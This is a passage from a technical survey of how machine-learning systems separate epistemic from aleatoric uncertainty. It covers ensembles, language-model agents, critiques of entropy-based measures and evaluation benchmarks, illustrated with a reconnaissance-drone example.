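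Engineers can't always calculate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately and add them, because one can affect the other. If a speed error carries a drone past a ridge into rougher air, the drone will meet gusts that the forecast left out.

### Forecasting a whole flight

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, want an agent to tell its user how likely it is to complete a task. They use a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens after each action. They run the agent's plan through the model many times, and the forecast is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds.

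A network trained on too little data makes errors, and a component that estimates noise from those errors will treat them as noise. The epistemic uncertainty then counts twice, once as disagreement and once as noise. To avoid this, Acharya and colleagues first train an ensemble in which each network predicts the full trajectory. They then pick one network at random and compute

aleatoric residual = observed trajectory − that network's forecast

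A second, generative network learns to produce realistic samples of these residuals. Adding a sample to an ensemble member's forecast gives one possible future. The samples do not have to follow a bell curve, which helps when a small disturbance can send the agent down one of two quite different paths.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a jointed arm had to push a ball to a target, with noise added to its movements. In the other, a drone had to reach a location in a given time while carrying a payload whose mass the model couldn't observe. For each task they also trained the models on less data, to raise the epistemic uncertainty. They scored 250 forecasts per task with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

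| Task and training data | Ensemble plus residuals | Single generative network | Bell-curve noise at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, full data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Arm, a tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, full data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, reduced data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method was far better than the two other methods on both tasks, and its forecasts for the arm were good in absolute terms. For the drone with reduced data, it was barely better than always predicting 50%, and the other two were worse than that baseline.

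These scores measure the accuracy of the forecast as a whole, so they don't show whether the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is right. As with other ensembles, an error that all the members share counts as aleatoric. Uncertainty about the payload's mass does too, although the ground crew could remove it by weighing the payload.

A forecast made before take-off can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), work done under the same DARPA contract, the agent compares each observation with what it predicted for that moment. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, and if the sum is below 0.05, it makes a new forecast and reports it to the operator. In a simulated delivery task with craters and dust, when the obstacles moved during the journey, this agent completed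 significantly more deliveries than one that forecast only at the start. The two did equally well when the obstacles stayed still.

A surprising observation is a warning of epistemic uncertainty because it suggests that the model is wrong. In this test, however, the agent's model was a copy of the simulator that lacked only the new obstacles, so its forecasts were sound again once the agent had seen them. After a surprise, a drone whose model has the physics wrong would make its new forecast with the same faulty model.

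*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes five indicators of an agent's confidence instead of two kinds of uncertainty. One assesses whether the agent's models represent the real world well enough, and another assesses the outcomes it expects. An operator could then see a favourable forecast next to a warning about the model that produced it.

### An order with two readings

Many newer agents run on large language models, which let them take orders in ordinary language, plan the steps and operate other software. These orders are often ambiguous. If an operator tells a drone to "check whether the bridge can carry tanks" and there are two bridges in its sector, more training would not help the drone work out which one the operator means.

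Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure this kind of uncertainty in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. An ordinary ensemble gives the same input to several models, but theirs gives several versions of the input to one model. A language model first writes possible clarifications, such as "the bridge means the north bridge". The agent's model then answers each clarified version several times, and the frequencies of its answers serve as probabilities. The entropy decomposition used for ensembles then applies with the roles reversed. Disagreement between the readings indicates aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from the order. The remainder, which is the average entropy of the answers to each reading, is roughly epistemic. If both readings are equally likely, the agent's answers might look like this:

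| | "Yes" for the north bridge | "Yes" for the south bridge | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has data on both bridges | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Agent has data on neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the first case, the agent should ask which bridge the operator means. In the second, that question would be pointless, and the agent needs information about the bridges. Hou and colleagues suggest letting the user choose from a displayed list of clarifications when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

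They tested whether the aleatoric part could pick out ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries such as one about the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country. The AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of the plain answers. On instructions they had deliberately made ambiguous, it was 0.813, compared with 0.660. With the data sets' own clarifications instead of generated ones, the aleatoric figures rose to 0.898 and 0.967 respectively. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in generating the right interpretations. If the south bridge is missing from the drone's map, the model will probably never suggest it, so the order will look clear.

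### Questions with several right answers

Clarification doesn't help when an order is clear but has more than one correct answer. If an operator asks for a place where a convoy can ford the river and there are three, a well-informed agent may name a different one each time it is asked, so its answers can vary as much as those of an agent that is guessing.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the distance between its distribution of answers, p, and the true distribution, p*, measured as Σ p* log(p*/p). When a question has only one right answer, this equals −log of the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely then assigns little to the right answer, so high entropy reliably indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

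When there are several right answers, that link disappears. For any predicted distribution p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is also p. It is at least log K if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, because that probability is at most 1/K. Both cases are possible for the same p, so no score computed from p alone can distinguish them. Ensembles have a similar problem. If three models each assign probability 1 to a different ford, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average may match the true distribution exactly.

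To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 questions from one existing collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and estimated how likely each answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions the fact. For a question about an essential component of the "fire triangle", the estimates are 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They call the two sets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, and compared them with TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer. The table shows how often each estimator correctly ranked a pair of questions by true epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover six language models.

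| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of repeated answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three language models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small networks reading the model's internal activity | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators ranked pairs the wrong way round more often than not.

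The proof holds for any model, but the size of the measured drop depends on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "heat" is always right about the fire triangle, yet it counts as highly uncertain because it never says "fuel" or "oxygen". An operator who needs only one usable ford would not call that ignorance. Other ways of counting gave similar distributions, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with more training data.

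The result doesn't contradict that of Hou and colleagues, whose method uses answers to several different inputs. But that method treats ambiguity in the input as the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The three fords would remain under every reading of the order, so the method would classify the agent's knowledge of them as ignorance.

Methods that do well on single-answer questions can still miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure only how consistent a model's answers are with one another. If an agent names the same impassable ford every time it is asked where to cross a river, it will appear certain even though it is wrong.

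### When the agent can ask

In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a poor fit for agents that hold conversations. Given only what the operator has said so far, the agent's doubt about which bridge to check is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But the agent can ask, which makes the same doubt reducible and therefore epistemic. If the operator doesn't know either, it becomes aleatoric again. Adding a thermal camera also changes the label, but an engineer does that between flights, while a conversational agent can ask in the middle of a task.

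They propose a separate category, underspecification, for cases where the user has left out information or hasn't made the task clear. More training can't remove it, because only the user has the missing information. They also want research on which questions an agent should ask and when it should stop, and on agents that explain their uncertainty in words, naming the competing possibilities and what could settle them. They accept that numbers are better when another machine must act on the uncertainty, and that the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" remain useful in training, for example when choosing which data to label.

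The new category helps an operator by pointing to a remedy. But the agent has to notice that something is missing, and language models have been bad at this. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the best model recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Matsnev (2026) tested newer models in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Before each action, the agent had to rate how incomplete its instructions were, from 0 to 1, and ask for clarification if the rating was 0.5 or higher. It reported its confidence in the action separately. The tasks were online shopping and household chores in text simulations, and half lacked a detail, such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug.

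Matsnev scored the agents' decisions to ask with F1, which combines the share of requests that were justified with the share of incomplete tasks that the agent caught. Averaged over five models, F1 was 0.68 on the chores, 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score, and 0.455 on shopping. An agent that asked every time would score 0.67, which makes these gains less impressive. The share of correct decisions averaged about 68% on the chores and 49% on shopping, where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-5.1 asked in only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping tasks. Across all the tests, agents with separate ratings also completed slightly fewer tasks than those with a single score (27.0% against 28.6%), apparently because they spent their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

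### Agents that judge their own progress

An operator supervising a long task may just want to know whether the agent is on course. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the uncertainty of a whole task as a sum of the uncertainty in the request and, at each step, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the response from the user or the software. None of these terms can be negative, so a clarifying question lowers the total only if it makes later steps more predictable. The paper points out that most existing methods track how uncertainty spreads from step to step but don't account for how an agent can reduce it by gathering information.

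Oh and colleagues tried three common estimators on simulated customer service tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.47 and 0.69, often close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers see no way to tell whether high uncertainty at a step means that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would work equally well.

Combining confidence values across steps can also mislead. Matsnev multiplied the agent's confidence at each step to get one score for the whole task. On the household chores, this score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. The score mostly reflected the number of steps, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks as the task gets longer, and the tasks that failed took more steps.

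Asking an agent for its chance of success works no better. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model to judge the result.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
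| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Confidence usually fell during the work, but by nearly the same amount in successful and failed attempts. Telling the judging agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty measured partway through long research tasks was of limited use for predicting failure early. Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so uncertainty about the current line may be a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct.

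*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, rather than judging the step itself, because several actions may be right at any point. Engineers can check this probability against results, which is harder to do for epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty alone. But it combines the two, so an operator who sees it fall to 40% can't tell whether to clarify the order, supply missing information or accept the risk.

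## Objections to the definitions and the formulas

Nobody can observe the epistemic uncertainty of a single prediction, so any estimate of it rests on a definition, and researchers use several. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. Other critics object to the formula that measures disagreement among models, which is the most common definition. Entropies in this section are in bits.

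### One vehicle, three answers

Suppose the enemy paints equal numbers of trucks and armoured vehicles with the new camouflage, which hides every difference between them. The right probability for "truck" is then 50%. The drone carries two models, neither of which was trained on the camouflage. One gives "truck" 85% and the other 95%, so their average is 90%.

| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Calculation | Result |
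|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among plausible models | Entropy of the average minus average entropy: 0.469 − 0.448 | 0.02 |
| Excess error over the best possible predictor | Average penalty for saying 90% minus that for saying 50%: 1.737 − 1 | 0.74 |
| What more data would remove | Entropy now minus entropy after unlimited data: 0.469 − 1 | −0.53 |

The penalty in the second row is −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer. Epistemic uncertainty is almost zero under the first definition, because the models nearly agree, but large under the second, because they are badly wrong. It is negative under the third because, with unlimited labelled pictures, the classifier would learn that these vehicles are about equally likely to belong to either class, and so would be less certain than it is now. All three definitions appear in the literature, and a screen that displayed "low epistemic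 uncertainty" here would be correct under the first.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, attributes this confusion to having only two words for too many quantities. It proposes starting from the decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects from the best available action, which equals variance if the loss is squared error and entropy if it is the penalty in the table. The reducible part is how much further data would lower that expected loss on average. Calculating it also requires specifying how the model learns and how the new data will be collected. The way data is collected matters for the drone because another million photographs from before the new camouflage appeared would not reduce the uncertainty about it.

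This makes the third definition precise but no easier to measure, because it depends on data that nobody has yet. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data. They want their view to replace the old vocabulary. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels, as long as anyone using them also states which quantity they mean and what task it serves. A display could show "the models disagree" or "unlike the training images" instead of "epistemic".

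### Complete ignorance gets a low score

The entropy formula measures disagreement as mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and finds that mutual information lacks some of them. The most important one it lacks is that the measure should be highest when the learner knows nothing.

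Statisticians usually represent knowing nothing by a uniform belief. In the drone's case, the share of armoured vehicles among images like this one could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. The total uncertainty is 1, which the formula divides into 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. The highest epistemic score, 1.00, goes to a learner who is sure that the share is either 0% or 100%. This learner has ruled out every value in between, so it knows more than the learner with the uniform belief.

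Something similar can happen in an ensemble. If four models with no information about a vehicle give "armoured vehicle" 10%, 35%, 65% and 90%, the formula gives 0.70 aleatoric and 0.30 epistemic. An operator would conclude that most of the uncertainty comes from the picture.

Mutual information can be defended as a measure of how much uncertainty a learner expects to lose with more data. If a coin of unknown bias has not yet been tossed, unlimited practice tosses would remove none of the uncertainty about a later toss if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin has two heads. Averaged over every possible bias, they would remove 0.28 bits, so the low score is correct by this measure. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information on these grounds, as long as training responds to new data roughly as Bayesian inference would.

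The expected reduction in entropy can still be far from the actual change. Suppose the coin is fair and the first toss comes up heads. A learner that started from the uniform belief now gives heads 67%, and the formula gives an expected reduction of 0.20, but unlimited tosses would raise the entropy from 0.92 to 1. Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated a fair coin and found that the error faded as the tosses accumulated. For an unfamiliar input, though, the model is always in the position of a learner that has seen few tosses. They also found that mutual information is a better guide to how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation, which may be why it works well for choosing which images people should label.

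The score is also expected to depend only on how widely the beliefs spread, not on where they lie. Two models that predict 40% and 60% get a score of 0.03, while two that predict 80% and 100% get 0.11, although the gap is the same. This seems less of a fault, since going from 80% to 100% rules out an answer.

Wimmer and colleagues are mistaken in a third complaint, that mutual information can fail to rise when beliefs spread further around the same average. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions lowers their average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged. Mutual information is the total minus the average, so it must rise. The requirement that a measure always rise with spread also conflicts with the requirement about ignorance. A belief split evenly between 0% and 100% has the same average as the uniform belief but is more spread out, so any measure that always rises with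 spread must rank it above complete ignorance.

### Replacements for mutual information

Sale and colleagues proposed their variance measure partly in response to this criticism. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object instead that the standard formula compares each model with the average of all the models, as if the average were the true model. Their replacement compares each model with every other model, since any of them might be the true one. It measures the difference between two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra penalty for using one model's probabilities when the other's are right.

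| Belief about the share of armoured vehicles | Mutual information | Variance | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.72 |
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 1 | 0.25 | Infinite |

Both replacements still rank the second belief above complete ignorance. Variance meets the requirement about location, because it gives the same score to 40% and 60% as to 80% and 100%. The table shows that variance still has the main violation found in mutual information, although Grünefeld and colleagues say that it avoids those violations. Pairwise divergence gives ignorance a higher score, but one model that gives the true answer a probability of zero can make the divergence infinite.

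Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, later showed that nine such measures, some of them new, all approximate one quantity, a comparison between the prediction of the model in use and that of the true model, which nobody knows. The measures differ in which model makes the prediction and in how they approximate the true model. The paper recommends matching the measure to the model in use. For example, if the operator's screen shows one chosen network's answer and the other networks serve only as a check, the useful figure is how far that network's prediction is from the others, rather than how far all the predictions are from their average.

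A more radical option is to replace the probability distribution that describes ignorance with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached. A uniform belief can mean that the learner knows nothing, or that it knows from long experience that all shares are equally common, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. A credal set avoids this ambiguity. The screen might show "48% to 52%" for the distant smudge in frame A and "0% to 100%" for the new camouflage in frame B. According to Jiménez and colleagues, credal sets are more expressive but harder to compute with, and they are not yet well established in machine learning.

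### Whether the two parts should add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before a classifier has learned anything, total and epistemic uncertainty should ideally both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, however noisy the images are. The difference is therefore at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and it should approach that value as the classifier learns.

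The entropy formula tends to err in the opposite direction. In ensembles trained on growing portions of CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate started high and then fell, even though the noise in the photographs had not changed. The formula averages the individual models' estimates of the noise, and models that have learned little also estimate noise poorly.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the method. After training on pictures of rectangles, an ensemble gave higher estimates of both when shown irregular polygons, while a Laplace approximation gave a higher estimate of almost only the epistemic part. An operator who switched between two drones using these methods would see different explanations for the uncertainty about the same unfamiliar shape.

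### Combinations that five models cannot produce

These objections would apply even to an ensemble of unlimited size. Christensen and colleagues found a further problem in small ensembles, where some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values can't occur. The impossible pairs all have an aleatoric uncertainty of at most log(2)/N, or 1/N bits, where N is the number of models.

With five models the limit is 0.2. Suppose all five are completely certain, so that aleatoric uncertainty is zero. With two possible answers, the models can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic uncertainty must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97. Any value in between requires at least one unsure model, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

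Keeping four models at probability 1 for "truck" and varying only the fifth adds as little as possible, so the table gives the largest epistemic part that five models can produce at each average confidence.

| Fifth model's probability of "armoured vehicle" | Average confidence in "truck" | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 98% | 0.094 | 0.048 |
| 37% | 92.6% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
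| 50% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 0.72 |

Whenever the average confidence is above about 92.6%, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part. At 98%, it makes up at least two thirds of the total, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. If the fifth model's probability s is small, the epistemic part is roughly (s/5) × log₂ 5 and the aleatoric part is roughly (s/5) × (log₂(1/s) + 1.44). As s shrinks, log₂(1/s) grows while log₂ 5 stays the same, so the aleatoric share approaches 100%.

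In a larger ensemble, all the uncertainty can be epistemic with the same 98% average. This happens if 49 of 50 models are certain of "truck" and one is certain of "armoured vehicle". Even ten models raise the threshold from 92.6% to about 97.8%, with about twice the computing.

Christensen and colleagues also tested the jackknife, a statistical correction that needs no extra models. It recalculates the epistemic estimate with each model left out in turn and uses the changes to extrapolate to a larger ensemble. In the 98% case above, it would raise the epistemic part from 0.048 to 0.074, still below the aleatoric part of 0.094. They warn that the correction is approximate and may fail for small ensembles, especially when predictions are close to certain.

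The exact boundary of the impossible region has been proved only for two answers. For more answers it is a conjecture supported by simulations. The objection also applies only to comparing the two parts for one image, so a classifier could still rank different images correctly by their epistemic uncertainty. But a display that labels each detection with its main kind of uncertainty would mark nearly every confident detection as aleatoric, including the confident mistakes about unfamiliar vehicles that an operator most needs to catch.

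### Larger networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that ensembles of larger networks disagreed less than ensembles of smaller ones. One would expect the opposite, because a network with more parameters can fit the same training images in more ways, which should leave more room for disagreement on anything the images leave open. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying the networks' width and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, wider networks had lower epistemic uncertainty for the same amount of data. On CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. This is the "hole" of the title. Monte Carlo dropout showed much the same pattern.

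For a given amount of data, the larger networks were somewhat more accurate, which might justify a small drop in epistemic uncertainty but not a low level after training on very few images. Ensembles of large networks trained on so few images were also worse than chance at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, because their epistemic uncertainty was lower for the house numbers. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Large networks trained on plenty of data detected the house numbers well.

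Kirsch's explanation starts from ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose each network is equally likely to give frame B's vehicle a 99% or a 1% chance of being armoured. An ensemble of many such networks has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.92. If each member is instead the average of 100 such networks, most members will give between 40% and 60%, and the epistemic uncertainty drops to about 0.007. Frame B now looks just like frame A, with a 50% chance and almost entirely aleatoric uncertainty, even though no network has learned anything about the camouflage.

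Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, because its layers add up the contributions of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. A theoretical parallel is that, under certain conditions, networks in the limit of infinite width all learn the same function from the same data, whatever their random starting weights, so disagreement disappears.

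Kirsch tested the explicit version with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Grouping them into increasingly large sub-ensembles reduced the disagreement on house numbers and made detection slightly worse. For the hidden version, Kirsch took one wide network trained on digits and found ten different subsets of its weights that could each still classify digits. These ten disagreed with each other nearly as much as the members of a real ensemble of equally wide networks. This shows that a wide network can contain parts that differ in ways not visible in its final output. But Kirsch acknowledges that this doesn't prove averaging causes the collapse, and results with larger pretrained networks were mixed.

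More recent networks show the same trend. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, with between 4 and 41 million parameters per network. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates both fell as the networks grew, but the epistemic estimate fell faster, and its share of the total dropped to about 20% in the largest networks. They attribute only part of this to the impossible combinations. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and for those a small ensemble can produce only a small epistemic share.

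In the same experiments, however, larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch likewise found that detection improved slightly with width on handwritten digits while disagreement shrank. The collapse therefore damages the size of the epistemic estimate more than its ability to rank images. If engineers install larger networks on a drone and keep the old warning threshold, the operator may get fewer warnings about vehicles that are no more familiar to the new networks than to the old ones. Coalition partners whose networks differ in size also could not compare their epistemic figures directly.

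### Errors that a whole family of models shares

Jiménez and colleagues describe a bias, an error that every model shares, that distorts the estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement between the models doesn't reflect a shared error, so the epistemic estimate is too low. The learned noise includes that error, so the aleatoric estimate is too high.

Suppose every network in an ensemble overestimates the range of vehicles on snow by 40 metres, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 metres. The learned variance is 40² + 10² = 1,700, so the display shows a standard deviation of about 41 metres, all of it labelled aleatoric. An operator who takes this for noise might average several readings, which would reduce the real noise but not the 40-metre error.

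Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks can share an error of this kind even when they are large enough to represent almost any function. Networks learn from limited data, and training methods are designed to favour smooth or simple solutions so that networks do not memorise noise. Both can bias every network in the same direction.

Researchers also disagree about whether the error counts as epistemic. Kato et al. (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe three views of errors that come from choosing the wrong type of model, and two of them exclude such errors from epistemic uncertainty. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, some researchers count these errors as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove them while the type of model stays the same. Others call them epistemic because engineers could choose a better type. An operator can't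 collect more data or change the type of model during a mission, but would want to know about a 40-metre error however it is classified.

Disagreement also misses part of the variation among models. To measure how much, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh data sets from an artificial problem and trained 10 networks on each, so that the results varied with both the data and the randomness of training. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks, all trained on one data set, underestimated this variation, as did every other method they tried, including ensembles that resample their training data.

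Some methods avoid the problem of bias by training a second model to predict the first one's errors on data held back from training, though the second model may also be wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. This guarantee holds for any underlying model, biased or not, but only on average and for data like those used to set it up. Conformal prediction also doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

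Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several methods together, checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating every epistemic estimate as a lower bound. A high figure on a drone's screen would then be a reason for caution, but a low one would be little evidence that the classifier has learned to recognize the vehicle. Even a high figure can be a false alarm when several answers are right, as with the three fords.

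## Tests of whether the two estimates measure different things

Nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a single prediction, so researchers testing the separation have to create known amounts of uncertainty or measure a proxy for it.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a test checks that the aleatoric figure on a drone's display rises for blurred pictures and the epistemic figure rises for new camouflage. A display that showed total uncertainty twice would pass, because the total rises in both cases. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) call this the "total uncertainty trap" in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They also require each estimate to stay constant when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

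The experiments change one kind of uncertainty at a time. They vary epistemic uncertainty by training the same network on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, and aleatoric uncertainty by randomly swapping a growing share of the training labels. With the entropy decomposition, an ensemble's epistemic estimate correctly fell as the training set grew and changed little as the labels got noisier. The aleatoric estimate should not have depended on the size of the training set, but it did, and its correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty was about 0.6. In an ensemble trained on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate was again sound, while the aleatoric estimate again varied with epistemic uncertainty.

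These manipulations do not fully separate the two uncertainties, because a network also learns less from noisy labels, which should raise its epistemic uncertainty somewhat. They also show only how the estimates change on average over a dataset. Testing the estimates on individual pictures requires a reference value for each picture.

Researchers usually use disagreement among the people who label the pictures as a stand-in for aleatoric uncertainty, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. But people can also disagree because they lack knowledge, so if half of them misjudged the new camouflage in frame B, a sharp picture would count as ambiguous. And a detection test checks only whether an image came from a different source, not how much the model has yet to learn about it.

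### Estimates that rise and fall together

Most of this work starts from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, in which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of these methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can divide. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by aleatoric estimate and again by epistemic estimate, then compared the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

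On ImageNet, the correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. An operator shown both estimates would almost always see them high together or low together, and would learn little from having both.

Some of this correlation may come from the pictures themselves. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so networks have also learned less about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by correlating annotators' disagreement with the networks' epistemic estimates, which gave at most 0.45. The true figure could be higher, because annotators' disagreement may be a noisy measure, and noise would lower any correlation calculated from it. For almost every method, even the best of up to fourteen scores correlated with disagreement at only 0.37 to 0.46.

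They did find that the plain network's own uncertainty was nearly unrelated to Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.15. Mahalanobis distance was the best score for spotting lightly damaged photographs and had no correlation with annotators' disagreement. This is encouraging, but the engineers had tuned the distance score on exactly that level of damage, and its advantage disappeared at the next level up. Damaged photographs are also an imperfect stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, because blur and noise remove information as well as making a picture unfamiliar. A low correlation is also weak evidence by itself, because random numbers would be uncorrelated with either score.

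### Simulated shapes and real scans

In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used both stand-ins together to test whether each estimate tracked the kind of uncertainty it was meant to measure and ignored the other kind. They tested segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image.

The first experiment used artificial three-dimensional scenes of spheres and cubes. Blurred edges, which three simulated annotators outlined differently, created the aleatoric uncertainty, and changes in colour, shape or position created the epistemic uncertainty. The second used lung scans in which four doctors had outlined each nodule, with some types of nodule missing from the training data. The third used networks trained on street scenes from a computer game, with some labels flipped at random, and tested on photographs of real streets as the unfamiliar images.

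| Question | Right answer | Artificial shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the aleatoric estimate follow ambiguity? | Yes | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Does the epistemic estimate follow ambiguity? | No | No | Often yes | No |
| Does the epistemic estimate detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the aleatoric estimate detect unfamiliar images? | No | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

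The two estimates separated well on the artificial shapes and least well on the lung scans. Doctors disagree mainly about the exact edge of a nodule, and there the epistemic estimate often tracked their disagreement too. In the street scenes, the flipped labels affected whole objects, such as a car or a pavement, which made the ambiguity easier to isolate.

Separating the estimates was also more useful when the familiar images were often ambiguous, because a score for total uncertainty then misclassifies many of them as unfamiliar. Separation is therefore more useful for a drone that often films distant smudges than for one that films only sharp pictures.

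Kahl and colleagues also weaken some of the early evidence. When Kendall and Gal compared familiar and unfamiliar scenes, they measured epistemic uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is total uncertainty in the standard decomposition. They also compared average scores between datasets without measuring how well the scores distinguished individual familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

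### Thirteen datasets with known uncertainty

In August 2026, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues published *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, a benchmark that uses no stand-ins for the true uncertainties. They took the inputs from 13 real tables of measurements, such as the chemistry of wines, and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. To do this, they drew a function at random from a known family, calculated an outcome for every row, and added noise of known size. Because they knew the family and the noise, they could work out which functions remained plausible given a model's training sample, and so how much it was possible to know about the outcome for any input.

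They define total uncertainty as the squared error to expect from the model's prediction, averaged over all those plausible functions. It has three components:

expected squared error = noise variance + variance among the plausible functions + (prediction − average of the plausible functions)²

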